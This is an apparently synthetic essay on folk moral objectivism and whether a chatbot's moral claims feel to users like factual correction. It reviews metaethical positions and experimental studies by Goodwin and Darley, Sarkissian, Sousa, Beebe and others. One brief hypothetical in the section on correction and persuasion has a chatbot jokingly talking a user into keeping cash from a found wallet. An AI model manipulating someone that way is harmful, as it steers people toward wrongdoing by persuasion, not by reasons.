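# Folk moral objectivism and whether AI moral claims feel like factual correction

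## Moral claims, factual claims and what it means to be corrected

Folk moral objectivism is the degree to which people without philosophical training treat moral claims as true or false regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Psychologists and philosophers have studied it in earnest for about two decades, mostly by asking people to interpret a disagreement between two people. Chatbots now make moral claims too. The same program can tell a user when a museum opens and that she owes her sister an apology. If she believes in moral truth, she might take the second statement much as she takes the first.

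A user might tell a chatbot that the finder of a lost wallet may keep the cash because the law allows it. The chatbot might reply that the local law requires the finder to hand the wallet in, and that keeping the cash would be wrong even if the law allowed it.

If the chatbot has the law right, reply (a) corrects the user's false belief about a fact, which she can check by looking up the law. Reply (b) comes in the same message, with the same grammar and even tone. But the words "even if" mean that (b) doesn't depend on what the law is, so no statute could show it to be right or wrong. Whether (b) also corrects her depends on what sort of claim it is, and philosophers disagree about that.

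### What "you were mistaken" could mean

The chatbot might add "you were mistaken", referring to the user's moral view that the finder may keep the cash, not to her view of the law.

Moral objectivists hold that a moral claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks about it. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) compares this to the shape of a computer screen, which would still be rectangular if we all believed it was round. For an objectivist, "you were mistaken" means the same thing about a moral claim as it does about a claim about the law. The user could be mistaken even if everybody in her town keeps lost cash with a clear conscience, and the chatbot could be mistaken too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that objective facts are the ones we can all be wrong about. Believing in moral truth therefore doesn't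 guarantee that anyone has access to it.

Non-objectivism here means any denial of this, though the encyclopedia uses the word only for the narrower view that moral facts exist but depend on us. The forms of non-objectivism differ greatly in what they imply about the wallet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines relativism as the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Keeping the cash could then be wrong by one town's standards and fine by another's. "You were mistaken" can still be true, but that depends on whose standards count. If the finder's standards count ("agent relativism"), we look at the finder's community. If the standards of whoever is judging count ("appraiser relativism", the more common version), it is unclear which community a chatbot judges from. On a newer kind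 of relativism, which Suikkanen sets out in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, the user and the chatbot can affirm and deny the same claim and each be right by their own standard, which philosophers call faultless disagreement. "You were mistaken" is then false by the user's standard.

The word "relativism" can mislead, because a relativist can also be an objectivist. Someone who believes that different duties bind different castes, and that this is simply how the universe is, is both, as the encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism notes. The relevant kind of relativism here is the view that a group's attitudes or practices set the standard.

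Simple subjectivists hold that a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitudes. "Keeping the cash is wrong" means "I disapprove of keeping the cash", and it is true if the speaker does disapprove. So the user was mistaken only if she was wrong about her own attitudes. The chatbot has not contradicted her, because (b) reports the chatbot's disapproval, if it has any. She could answer "what you say is true, but keeping it isn't wrong", and Suikkanen remarks of a parallel case that this would be a very strange thing to say. Ayer raised a different objection in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), which is that a man can confess that he sometimes approves of what is wrong without contradicting himself. Subjectivists can soften the view by tying moral claims to the attitudes a person would have if she were better informed and more imaginative. Then the user may well have been mistaken, if picturing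 the owner without the rent money would make her disapprove of keeping it.

Error theorists hold that moral claims aim at the truth and always miss it, because nothing in the world is really right or wrong. They stand to morality roughly as atheists stand to talk about God. On their account the user was mistaken to think that the finder has a moral permission, but the chatbot is mistaken too, and if she adopts its view she trades one untruth for another. (If by "may keep" she meant only that keeping the cash is not wrong, the error theorist seems stuck with saying that she was right.)

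According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes closer to approval and disapproval than to beliefs. On their view, such sentences are therefore not true or false in any substantial sense. The classic statement is Ayer's chapter *Critique of Ethics and Theology*, where "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of horror. For Ayer, two people who differ over whether stealing is wrong cannot strictly contradict each other, so neither can be mistaken about it.

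Ayer knew that people argue about morals. He thought that in such arguments we try to show the other person that he is mistaken about the facts of the case, and hope that his attitude will follow. Reply (a) to the user who found the wallet is an argument of this kind. If she thought keeping the cash was fine only because it was legal, learning the law may be enough to change her mind. On Ayer's view, reply (b) makes no such argument. It only expresses disapproval and tries to influence the user, since he also thought that moral words serve to arouse feeling and prompt action. If the user already condemns taking other people's property, the chatbot can still argue that keeping the cash is an instance of it. That is a question of fact, so she could be mistaken about it.

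Quasi-realists also think that moral judgments express attitudes, but they hold that speakers are still entitled to call these judgments true, false or mistaken without accepting the objectivist's account of moral talk. So they consider the chatbot's remark legitimate, and take it to mean roughly that the user's view would not survive some improvement in her outlook. Egan, however, argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this reading fails for the deepest errors.

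The user can argue back without settling any of this, because people can reject a moral claim without accusing anyone of error. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe gave participants a story about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. One speaker says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and another, Jim, replies, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In some versions Jim is contradicting a classmate, in others a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. When the speakers came from very different backgrounds, participants tended to say that the two disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. The paper compares this to a simpler exchange in which one friend says "let's get a coffee" and the other says "no, let's get a beer", where the two disagree but neither has said anything false.

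So a user might hear a chatbot's moral claim as disagreement without accepting that she was mistaken. How often that happens probably depends on whether she sees the chatbot as more like a classmate or more like an extraterrestrial, which is an open question.

### Correction, the sense of correction and persuasion

With reply (a), three things usually happen together: the chatbot corrects the user, she feels corrected, and she changes her mind because of what it wrote. They may not happen together with (b), though it is easy to assume they do.

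Here, a reply *corrects* the user if she held a mistaken view and the reply identifies the mistake and gives the right answer, whether or not she agrees. The *sense of correction* is her impression that her view was mistaken and has been put right, not merely changed. A reply *persuades* her if it causes her to change her mind, by good means or bad.

Each of these can occur alone. Correction occurs alone when, for example, a chatbot accurately states the law to a user who is mistaken about it, and she dismisses the answer because she is sure she knows better. She has been corrected, but she neither believes the answer nor feels corrected.

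Reversing the case shows how persuasion can occur without correction. The user plans to hand the wallet in, but the chatbot jokingly talks her out of it, saying that nobody hands in cash and the owner has surely written it off, so she keeps the money. The chatbot has corrected her only if keeping it was the better choice. She may not feel corrected either, and may instead feel that she has loosened up a little.

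Isolating the sense of correction takes a more contrived example. Suppose the law does allow finders to keep cash, so the user was right. While the chatbot is still producing its answer, she half-remembers a school lesson about lost property and wrongly decides that the law requires handing the cash in. Then reply (a) appears, which is also wrong, and she thinks she had the law backwards and is glad she asked. She feels corrected, but her original belief was right, and the reply did not change her mind because she had already changed it.

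The story is artificial, but milder versions of it may be common. People are not always good at telling what changed their minds, and it is convenient to credit a confident reply.

The separation matters more for moral claims, because whether (b) corrects the user depends on which metaethical position is true, while whether she feels corrected depends at least partly on which one she takes for granted. If Ayer was right, a convinced objectivist can feel corrected by (b) although there was nothing to correct. If the objectivists are right, a user who thinks of morality as taste can have a real error pointed out to her and experience it as a clash of preferences. In either case, neither she nor we could tell from her feeling whether she had been corrected.

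### Four conditions for feeling corrected about a moral claim

What would have to be in place for the user to feel corrected by (b), and not just contradicted or talked round? Plausibly four things:

1. She thinks the claim has a right answer.
2. She thinks she could be wrong about it.
3. She takes the source to be informed and impartial.
4. She changes her judgment.

This analysis is a hypothesis, and no experiment supports it as a whole. It would count against the analysis if many people met all four conditions and still described the episode as a change of taste, or if many lacked one of the conditions and still reported feeling corrected. Some of the conditions seem better supported than others.

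Someone can think there is a right answer without being an objectivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism uses the example of a diamond. It is made of carbon regardless of what we think, but its price of $1,000 depends on what we think, and it would be worth more if we all thought so. A single buyer can still get the price wrong, and a jeweller can correct him. Similarly, a relativist user could feel corrected about lost property if she came to believe that she had misjudged what her own community's standards require. Objectivism should therefore make this condition easier to meet, but a user who rejects objectivism can still meet it.

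A user who believes there is a truth about the wallet may still not think she could be wrong about it. If she is certain that she already knows the truth, (b) will seem to her to be the chatbot's error. Even researchers can confuse believing there is a truth with being certain of having it. In the best-known questionnaire, by Goodwin and Darley, "the other person is surely mistaken" counted as an objectivist answer and "it could be that you are mistaken" as a subjectivist one, according to Pölzler and Wright's review. Yet someone who says "I might be wrong about this" seems to presuppose that there is something to be wrong about.

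That kind of self-doubt is a normal part of moral talk. Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* counts "I believe that p, but I might be mistaken", where p is a moral claim, among the ordinary judgments that quasi-realists hope to preserve. Moral disagreement also seems to give people a reason to reconsider, and Sodoma (2023) observes that philosophers often assume this is because disagreement indicates that somebody has made a mistake. If the disagreement were faultless, it would be puzzling why the user should take (b) as a reason to doubt herself, which Suikkanen raises as a problem for the newer relativism. A relativist of that sort might find (b) interesting, even moving, without thinking that she had been wrong.

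The condition about the source is the most open to doubt. It makes sense for (a), where the user wants a source that knows the law and has no stake in the wallet. For (b), it is less clear what it would mean for a source to be informed. People seem unwilling to defer to experts when they form moral views, and the encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism mentions this as possible evidence that common sense is less objectivist than assumed. A user could trust the chatbot completely on the law without giving it any special authority on right and wrong.

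She might also feel corrected without trusting the chatbot. Suppose it asks what she would want a stranger to do with *her* wallet, and she sees at once that she has been making an exception for herself. That could feel like having an error put right, even if the question came from a rude stranger or from someone who wanted the cash for himself. If instead she adopts (b) because the chatbot holds it, without seeing why, that is *moral deference*, which depends entirely on her trust in the source. So trust is probably needed for her to feel corrected by a bare assertion like (b), but may not be needed when the reply comes with an argument she can check for herself.

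Feeling corrected involves, almost by definition, a change in her judgment. If she reads (b), finds it well put and still thinks that the finder may keep the cash, she won't feel that she has been corrected. She might also move only partway, from "it's fine" to "I'm not sure", which is more a loss of confidence than a correction. A changed judgment doesn't have to change what she does, since she may come to think that keeping the money is wrong and still keep it.

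The events may not happen in the order listed. A user might change her mind because she believes there is a right answer, doubts her own and trusts the chatbot. But she might also change it for some other reason, such as the fluency of the reply or her tiredness with the subject, and draw on her belief in moral truth only afterwards, when she explains the change to herself. In that case, objectivism would not make her easier to persuade. It would affect only whether she remembers the episode as learning something or as giving in. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would have to measure her view of the claim before the chatbot replied as well as her final judgment, and ask how she understood the change.

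## How strongly people treat moral claims as objective

The user who found the wallet will presumably feel corrected about keeping the cash only if she thinks the question has a right answer. Philosophers have long assumed that most people think moral questions in general have right answers, usually without asking them. Two psychologists at Princeton tested this assumption by asking people, and most later researchers have either copied their method or disputed it.

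### Two questions and a score

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, thought it wouldn't work to ask people directly whether they were objectivists, because everyone would understand the question differently. Instead, they asked people what they thought of someone who disagreed with them.

In the first experiment, 50 undergraduates each read 26 statements: five about facts, eight about ethics, five about social conventions and eight about taste. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), then said whether it was a true statement, a false statement, or "an opinion or attitude". Questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or an opinion, or whether it can have a correct answer, are called *truth-aptness measures*.

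While the student worked on an unrelated task, the experimenter picked out five statements on which she had a strong view (a rating of 1, 2, 5 or 6), always two ethical statements and one from each of the other three categories. She then learned that a previous test-taker sharply disagreed with her about all five. For each, she could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that she might be mistaken herself, or she could write in another answer. This is a *disagreement measure*, which tests whether someone thinks that one of two people who disagree must be mistaken.

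Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Here is how they would have scored an invented student.

| Statement | Agreement | True, false or opinion? | The person who disagrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 6 | true | surely mistaken | 3 |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is morally bad | 6 | true | surely mistaken | 3 |
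| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is morally wrong | 6 | opinion | surely mistaken | 2 |
| Calling teachers by their first names without permission is wrong | 5 | true | neither need be mistaken | 2 |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 5 | opinion | neither need be mistaken | 1 |

Her ethics score is 2.5, the average of the 3 and the 2. The agreement ratings don't affect it, except that a rating of 3 or 4 would have kept a statement off the list.

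A score of 2 can mean two different things. The student's answer about first names makes sense for a subjectivist, who can call a statement true by her own standards and allow that it may be false by someone else's. Her answer about the exam is harder to make sense of, because she called the wrongness only an opinion but said that anyone who disagrees is surely mistaken. Goodwin and Darley suspected that answers like this came from wavering or confusion. In the first experiment, such answers were the more common of the two kinds of mixed answer about ethics, 17 against 11.

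A footnote in the original paper classifies "it could be that you are mistaken" as an objectivist answer, contrary to what Pölzler and Wright report. This barely affects the results, since almost nobody chose that answer.

### Averages and single statements

The second experiment used the same 26 statements with 71 undergraduates and five students from Princeton's theological seminary. Goodwin and Darley worried that people might say "true" merely to show that they were confident, so for the first question they instead asked whether there can be a correct answer as to whether the statement is true. Someone can say yes to that without knowing the answer.

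The table gives the results of both experiments. The scores come from the five statements picked for each student, and the percentages from all 26.

| | Score, Experiment 1 | Called true, Experiment 1 | Score, Experiment 2 | Can have a correct answer, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.91 | 84% | 2.70 | 89% |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 37% | 2.60 | 53% |
| Conventions | 2.00 | 55% | 1.97 | 64% |
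| Tastes | 1.34 | 7% | 1.43 | 17% |

(For statements that students tended to reject, "called true" gives the percentage who called them false.)

In the first experiment, the scores fell in the expected order, and each step down was statistically reliable. Half of the 100 answers about ethics received the maximum score of 3. In the second experiment, 107 of 152 (about 70%) did, and the small difference between ethics and facts was no longer statistically reliable. On their own, the scores suggest that these students considered ethics nearly as factual as geography.

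In the first experiment, the share of students who called a moral statement true varied widely between statements. 61% called it true that robbing a bank for holiday money is bad, 58% that cheating on the lifeguard exam is wrong, and 36% that giving anonymously to charity is good. 8% called it true that helping a dying friend to die is permissible, and 2% each said the same of abortion and of research on embryonic stem cells.

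How strongly the students agreed with each statement explains some of this spread, but not all of it. They clearly leaned towards permitting stem cell research, averaging 4.58 out of 6 for agreement, but hardly any of them called that view true. They agreed most strongly that racial discrimination is wrong (5.86), yet 46% called its wrongness an opinion.

Changing the first question raised the figures, but the gaps remained. In the second experiment, 83% said there can be a correct answer about bank robbery, and 22% said so about abortion. Most students also classified some ethical statements differently from others. Only 13 of the 50 in the first experiment and 9 of the 76 in the second classified all eight the same way.

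Ethics probably caught up with facts partly because the factual statement changed for most students. In the first experiment, nearly everyone got the statement about Boston. In the second, most got the statement that humans evolved from earlier primates, which many Americans dispute. Students who got evolution scored 2.64 on it, while those who still got Boston scored 2.87. Scores for facts fell at least as much as scores for ethics rose.

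### Three complications

The ethics scores cover only a narrow range of moral issues. The second stage used only statements on which a student had a strong view, and the experimenters tried to give everyone similar ones, so the same few kept coming up. In the first experiment, 84% of the students answered about the lifeguard exam, and nearly all of them about either the bank robbery or a shooting on a crowded street. Nobody answered about abortion or stem cells. The experimenters had a good reason for choosing statements this way, since they wanted to compare moral claims with facts and tastes that people held about as firmly. But the score of 2.56 is therefore roughly a score for cheating and violent crime. It would almost certainly have been lower if every student had answered about all eight ethical statements.

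The second complication is that students called statements about conventions true more often than ethical ones, 55% against 37%. In the second experiment they were also more willing to say that such statements can have a correct answer. Two traffic rules, both classed as conventions, are largely responsible. 86% of the students called it true that driving round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road is wrong, and 80% said the same of running a red light at a busy junction. Both figures are higher than for any ethical statement. Goodwin and Darley reply that such rules are arbitrary in origin but matter a great deal once they are in force, and so are not typical conventions. That seems fair, because although the side we drive on is arbitrary, whether we may risk killing somebody is not, and a student could reasonably have taken both statements as moral.

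Even without the traffic rules, the other three conventions, about first names, pyjamas in a seminar and talking through a lecture, average 36%, level with ethics. So on the first question alone, these students did not treat morality as a whole as more factual than etiquette. Ethics comes out ahead in the combined score, which adds the question about disagreement and leaves out nearly all the contested moral issues.

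A third complication is that people who agree strongly with a moral statement also tend to treat it as objective (the correlation was 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second), and students agreed more strongly with the ethical statements than with the conventions. To adjust for this, Goodwin and Darley rescaled the objectivity score to match the six-point agreement scale and subtracted each student's agreement from it. In the first experiment, facts still scored reliably higher than ethics, but ethics no longer scored reliably higher than conventions. In the second, ethics still scored reliably higher than conventions after the same adjustment. The gap between ethics and conventions is therefore probably real, but the first experiment is not enough to establish it.

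Strength of opinion can't fully explain why people treat a claim as objective either. Students agreed very firmly that Bill Clinton was a better public speaker than George W. Bush (5.52), but 88% of them called that an opinion.

How much the choice of statements matters becomes clearer from a study at another university. Beebe, in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, gave 192 students at the University at Buffalo a similar list of 24 claims with a single question about each: if someone disagrees with you, can you both be correct, or must at least one of you be mistaken? The students said that someone must be mistaken in 64% of answers about facts, 34% of answers about ethics and 10% of answers about taste. The order is the same as at Princeton, but the figure for ethics is about half of what the second Princeton experiment would lead one to expect. Beebe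 suggests that his imaginary opponents were easier to be generous to than Goodwin and Darley's supposedly real ones. A simpler explanation, which may account for more of the difference, is that his students answered about abortion and assisted death as well as robbery. (They also let both sides be right in a third of the factual cases, which is one reason to wonder what such questions measure.)

### Consensus

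People seem to think that moral questions about bank robbery have a right answer but those about abortion do not, perhaps because nearly everyone agrees about bank robbery.

In a study described in *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (Goodwin and Darley, 2009), participants saw moral beliefs as more objective when they expected more Americans to agree with them. They rated the objectivity of twelve beliefs and estimated what percentage of Americans would agree with each. Three beliefs were about direct harm or injustice, such as assault; three about symbolic offences, such as giving a Nazi salute to a Jewish crowd at a sports event; three about admirable acts, such as a risky rescue of a swimmer; and three about abortion and euthanasia. Across the beliefs, expected agreement and perceived objectivity had a correlation of 0.84. The link held after allowing for how strongly participants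 themselves agreed.

The causation behind that correlation could run either way. Someone who finds it obvious that assault is wrong may conclude that everyone else thinks so too. In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?*, Goodwin and Darley (2012) manipulated consensus directly by giving students invented figures for how many others at their university shared their view on a moral question. As Beebe recounts it, students who were told that a majority agreed with them were more likely to say that the question had a correct answer than those who were told that far fewer did. So believing that others agree does make people more likely to treat a moral claim as objective, though the reverse may also happen.

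In a milder test, Beebe asked 195 more students how much people in their society disagree about a claim before asking them the question about mistakes. The earlier group had answered in the opposite order. Objectivist answers about ethics made up 29% of the new group's responses, compared with 34% of the earlier group's, while answers about facts and tastes did not differ reliably. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented figures because the effect is small and the two groups were recruited separately.

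From a philosopher's point of view, this is an odd thing to be influenced by. The number of stars in the universe is either even or odd, though nobody knows which, and no poll could change that. Agreement can be evidence that an answer is right, but it is much less clear why it should bear on whether there is a right answer at all. If people do reason this way, a chatbot that says "most people would hand it in" might make the question about the wallet seem more factual, as well as making its own answer more credible. This is an extrapolation, because the experimenters supplied the figures in these experiments, and the figures were about fellow students.

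### Condemning and praising

Participants in the twelve-belief study were also more objectivist about the wrongness of bad acts than about the goodness of admirable ones. Each of the six offences had a higher average score than any of the three good deeds, again after allowing for strength of agreement. Goodwin and Darley's 2012 paper reports the same contrast, as does their first study, where bank robbery scored higher than giving to charity.

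It isn't clear why participants treated statements about bad acts as more objective than statements about good ones. The former used the word "wrong" and the latter used "good", so participants might have been responding to the difference between a rule and a value. Goodwin and Darley considered this in 2009 and thought it unlikely for the good deeds, because calling a rescue morally right makes it sound more obligatory than calling it good, and people would presumably be even slower to treat that as an objective truth. Goodwin and Darley were less sure about the bad acts. The acts also differ in many other ways, and no comparison between different statements can rule out those differences as the cause.

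In a study that held the moral question constant, Beebe described a company's chief executive to 160 people recruited online. The company either protected the environment or polluted it, and the executive believed either that harming the environment is wrong or that it isn't. Participants were asked whether, if someone disagreed with the executive, one side must be mistaken. When the company polluted and the executive saw nothing wrong with that, 75% gave the objectivist answer, yes. When the company protected the environment and the executive held the same belief, 43% did. Overall, bad conduct reliably increased objectivist answers, while the content of the belief made no reliable difference. So part of what looks like a view about the status of a moral claim may be a reaction to someone's bad behavior.

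If people treat blame as more objective than praise in cases of lost property too, "it would be wrong to keep the cash" should sound more like a factual claim to the user than "it would be good of you to deliver the wallet in person."

### Who the other person is

In the studies so far, the other party to the disagreement was usually someone much like the participants. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that this similarity was hiding relativist intuitions, and they explain why by analogy with the seasons. People in New York would probably say that someone who denies that January is a winter month must be wrong. They know that January falls in summer in Australia, but they aren't thinking about Australia when they answer.

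The researchers used two stories, one in which Dylan stabs a passerby and another in which Horace kills his youngest child for being unattractive. They asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York to imagine that a classmate thinks the act is wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. For some students, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, from an invented Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main aim is to increase the number of regular pentagons in the universe. Students then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

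With Sam the average was 5.4, with the Mamilon 4.4 and with the Pentar 3.2. Students were assigned to the three versions at random, so the judge's identity caused the difference. Follow-up studies ruled out several simple explanations. A further 61 students saw all three judges side by side and still answered differently for each (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), so they evidently didn't regard the difference as a slip. Another 118 students read versions in which the stabber or the child-killer was either American or Algerian. His nationality made no reliable difference overall, but the judge's identity still did. The students also weren't simply indulgent towards Mamilons. When a Mamilon thought that pasta grows on trees, or that Napoleon flew into battle by helicopter, students at Duke University tended to say that somebody must be wrong (5.5). They were much less inclined to say so about moral disagreements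 (3.3).

Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people have no fixed commitment to moral objectivism, and drift towards relativism as they take more distant points of view seriously. The results could also be explained by participants doubting that a Pentar, an extraterrestrial in the experiments, understood what a stabbing is when it said that stabbing the passerby was permissible.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Folk Moral Objectivism*. They first repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and found the same decline (5.8, 4.9 and 4.3). They also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Participants mostly assumed that the American student knew the victim did not want to be hurt (5.7 out of 7), but mostly did not assume this of the Pentar (3.4). Those who did assume it gave more objectivist answers. This was only a correlation, and the judge's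 identity still made a difference after the researchers controlled for the assumption.

They then rewrote the stories so that the victim was innocent and stabbed against his will, the child was healthy, and the second judge denied that the act was wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants could say that only the American who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. When both judges were American, 82% gave the objectivist answer. With the Amazonian judge 74% did, which was not reliably fewer, and with the extraterrestrial 53% did.

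In a further experiment, with 238 participants, the researchers varied what the extraterrestrial could feel and understand. When it felt no pain, love or friendship and did not understand that people dislike being stabbed, 48% of participants said that only the American was correct. The figure was 70% when it lacked those feelings but understood that people dislike being stabbed, close to the 74% for an extraterrestrial with ordinary human feelings.

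This considerably weakens the case for a hidden relativism, because much of what looked like tolerance for an alien morality seems to have been people excusing ignorance. Some of the case remains, though. Among participants who imagined the judge that understood pain but couldn't feel it, 23% still said that both judges were correct, compared with 6% of those who imagined the judge with human feelings.

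None of the judges in these stories was a machine. A chatbot in some ways fits the role of the judge that understands without feeling. If people treat it as they treated that extraterrestrial, most would think that only one side can be right when it contradicts them about an unjust act. But a user may suspect that a chatbot doesn't really understand what it is like to lose a month's rent, and then she could dismiss its verdict without any view about moral truth.

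Beebe found another influence of this kind, which might make chatbots' moral claims seem less objective. He showed 360 people online a claim, attributed to a man called Mark, about stem cell research, lying for a friend accused of murder, or mistreating the American flag. When Mark had no picture, 46% of those who disagreed with him said that either they or Mark must be mistaken. When a computer-generated face appeared above the claim, between 60% and 67% did, and it hardly mattered whether the face looked trustworthy or threatening. Beebe thinks that a face makes the disagreement more concrete. In another of his studies, giving opponents a name and a degree subject had a similar effect, but he points out that these opponents were also fellow students, which might explain the result.

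### Harm and injustice

The evidence is mixed on whether harm explains why people view bank robbery and abortion differently. In the twelve-belief study, participants were no more objectivist about assault and cheating than about flag burning and the Nazi salute. They may have thought the symbolic offences hurt people just as badly, but an act didn't have to cause physical harm for them to be as objectivist about it.

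Sousa and colleagues argue that whether people treat a moral claim as objective depends on whether they see the act as unjust. In their last two experiments, participants judged scenarios in which an Amazonian tribesman kills his child or stabs a young man with his whole society's approval. The researchers varied his reason. In the unjust version of the killing, the child is healthy but unattractive. In the other, the child has a deadly contagious disease and little chance of survival. An outsider then says that the act is wrong regardless of what the tribe thinks. In the second of these experiments, with 254 participants, 92% said the outsider was correct about the unjust killing, compared with 37% for the other killing. For the stabbing, the figures were 81% when an elder did it to show his power, 43% when it was a rite of passage and 47% when it was a punishment for theft. Participants'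 ratings of how unjust the act was predicted their answers, but their ratings of how much pain it caused did not.

The manipulation clearly worked, and the experiments show that injustice leads people to judge an act wrong whatever the local customs are. They don't show that people think questions about unjust acts have right answers while questions about other acts have none, because a participant who rejected the outsider's claim could still believe in a right answer. For example, someone who thinks it is *objectively permissible* to end a dying child's suffering would also have to say that the outsider is incorrect. The researchers acknowledge this, and their hypothesis is only about when people regard an act as objectively wrong.

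The result still seems relevant to the wallet case. The user who is thinking of keeping the cash may see it as a windfall or as a small theft from somebody who needs the money. If the chatbot's reply moves her from the first view to the second, it may change both her answer and how objective the question feels to her.

### Age, religion and country

Researchers can't assign people an age, a religion or a country, so most of the evidence on whether these affect how strongly people treat moral claims as objective comes from comparing groups that also differ in other ways.

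Children are more objectivist than adults, at least in the cases researchers have tested. In *Can only one person be right?*, Heiphetz and Young (2016) showed 84 children aged four to six pairs of people who disagreed, and asked whether only one of them could be right or both could. They asked 49 adults the same question. Some of the disagreements were easy, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull their hair. Others compared two similar acts, such as stamping on someone's foot and hitting them, or helping with a project and baking someone cookies.

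Children said that only one person could be right about the easy moral cases as often as they said it about facts. Adults said it less often about the easy moral cases than about facts, and their answers on those moral cases did not differ reliably from an even split. Every adult said that both people could be right about the cookies. Children gave more objectivist answers than adults in every category except facts. Both age groups answered differently on the easy and close moral cases, and the difference was larger among adults. A second study with 137 children and 119 adults left out the facts and opinions and found much the same results.

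These differences are between age groups at one point in time, and the groups were also tested differently, since the children talked to an experimenter in a museum and the adults filled in a form online. The hard cases were hard only because the two acts were about equally good or bad. Adults who said both sides could be right about cookies might simply have thought that neither act was better than the other.

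How objectivism changes later in life is less clear. Beebe reports that it dipped during the college years in a survey he and Sackris conducted of about 2,500 people aged 12 to 88. If that is right, the many studies that rely on students may underestimate how objectivist other people are. But Pölzler and Wright note that their own data on adults of different ages conflict with that survey.

Religion is more consistently linked to objectivism, though the evidence comes mostly from Princeton students. When Goodwin and Darley pooled their first two experiments, the 84 participants who did not base their ethics on a supreme being averaged 2.43 for ethics. The 27 who did, but thought that there could be right and wrong without God, averaged 2.65. The 12 who based their ethics on a supreme being and denied or doubted that there could be right and wrong without God averaged 2.95, very nearly the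 maximum, but this group is very small. In a third experiment, with 247 students, basing one's ethics on God predicted objectivism more consistently than believing in God did, and political views made no difference. It is unclear whether basing ethics on God makes people more objectivist or the reverse. According to Pölzler and Wright, other researchers have made people more objectivist by prompting them to think about God, but Pölzler and Wright are unsure whether such results replicate.

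There is less evidence on differences between countries. Sarkissian and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 151 students in Singapore, partly to find out whether American students were just being polite about foreigners. The Singaporean students were also less inclined to say that someone must be wrong when the second judge was more alien, though the effect was much weaker. Pölzler and Wright's review mentions a cross-cultural study by Beebe, Qiaoan, Wysocki and Endara, in which people again treated some moral claims as objective and others not, and objectivism again went with strong opinions and perceived consensus. Both studies suggest that the pattern is not peculiar to Americans, but they don't show how objectivist people in most of the world are.

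### Metaethical pluralism

People tend to treat some moral claims as objective and others as not, a pattern psychologists call *metaethical pluralism*. It is the best-replicated result in this field, even though Goodwin and Darley stressed in their first paper how objectivist people were.

People's answers vary widely from one moral claim to another, even when they decide for themselves which claims are moral. Some of the variation may arise because researchers count statements as moral that participants don't. People may say that abortion is a matter of opinion, for example, because they don't regard it as a moral issue. Beebe notes that when Wright, Grandjean and McWhite let participants sort the statements themselves, around 40% classified early abortion as a personal matter, and large majorities said the same of giving anonymously to charity. But Pölzler and Wright report that in this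 group's studies, which used Goodwin and Darley's questions, the share of objectivist answers still ranged from 5% to 85% across the statements that participants themselves mostly counted as moral. Studies with other measures have also found that the same person gives objectivist answers about some moral claims and not about others. Whether people lean towards objectivism overall is much less settled, and the results depend a great deal on how researchers ask.

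Goodwin and Darley thought that people were not particularly consistent about which moral claims they treat as objective, and compared them to reasoners who are swayed by an argument's content when they should attend to its logical form. Beebe calls this uncharitable, and he has a point. The assumption that all moral claims must have the same status comes from philosophers, and a person could sensibly hold that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks but that each of us should decide how much to give to charity. But it is hard to think of a sensible view on which a claim becomes more objective because people are shown the face of the person denying it. The variation probably reflects both what people believe about particular moral questions and the circumstances in which they are asked.

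So knowing the general outlook of the user with the wallet would not tell us much. She may be an objectivist about keeping a stranger's rent money but not about eating meat, and a chatbot could raise both in the same conversation. The wallet case seems closer to the lifeguard exam than to abortion, because it involves a plain injustice and most people would probably condemn keeping the money. But that is a guess based on the kinds of claims researchers have tested, and a user who believes in "finders keepers" might not see any injustice.

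## Whether the experiments measure belief in objective moral truth

The user who found the wallet thinks that the finder may keep the cash. Suppose that, before the chatbot replied, a researcher had told her that somebody disagreed, and she had ticked "the other person is surely mistaken". Goodwin and Darley would have counted that answer as a sign that she believes in objective moral truth. It might be one, but people with quite different views about moral truth, or no view at all, could tick the same box.

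### Different views behind the same answer

If the user and her opponent live in a town whose standards let finders keep cash, a cultural relativist, who judges by those standards, should also say that the opponent is mistaken. Pölzler and Wright point out in their review that Goodwin and Darley's students were in this position because the imagined opponent came from their own culture. To distinguish relativists from objectivists, a researcher has to describe a disagreement between cultures, as Sarkissian and colleagues did with the Mamilon.

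Truth-aptness measures have a similar problem, which Pölzler (2016) examines one metaethical view at a time in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*. A subjectivist who disapproves of keeping the cash can call "keeping the cash is wrong" true, and an error theorist can call it false. Neither believes in objective moral truth, but Goodwin and Darley's scoring would count both as objectivists. Asking whether there can be a correct answer doesn't help, since both would say yes.

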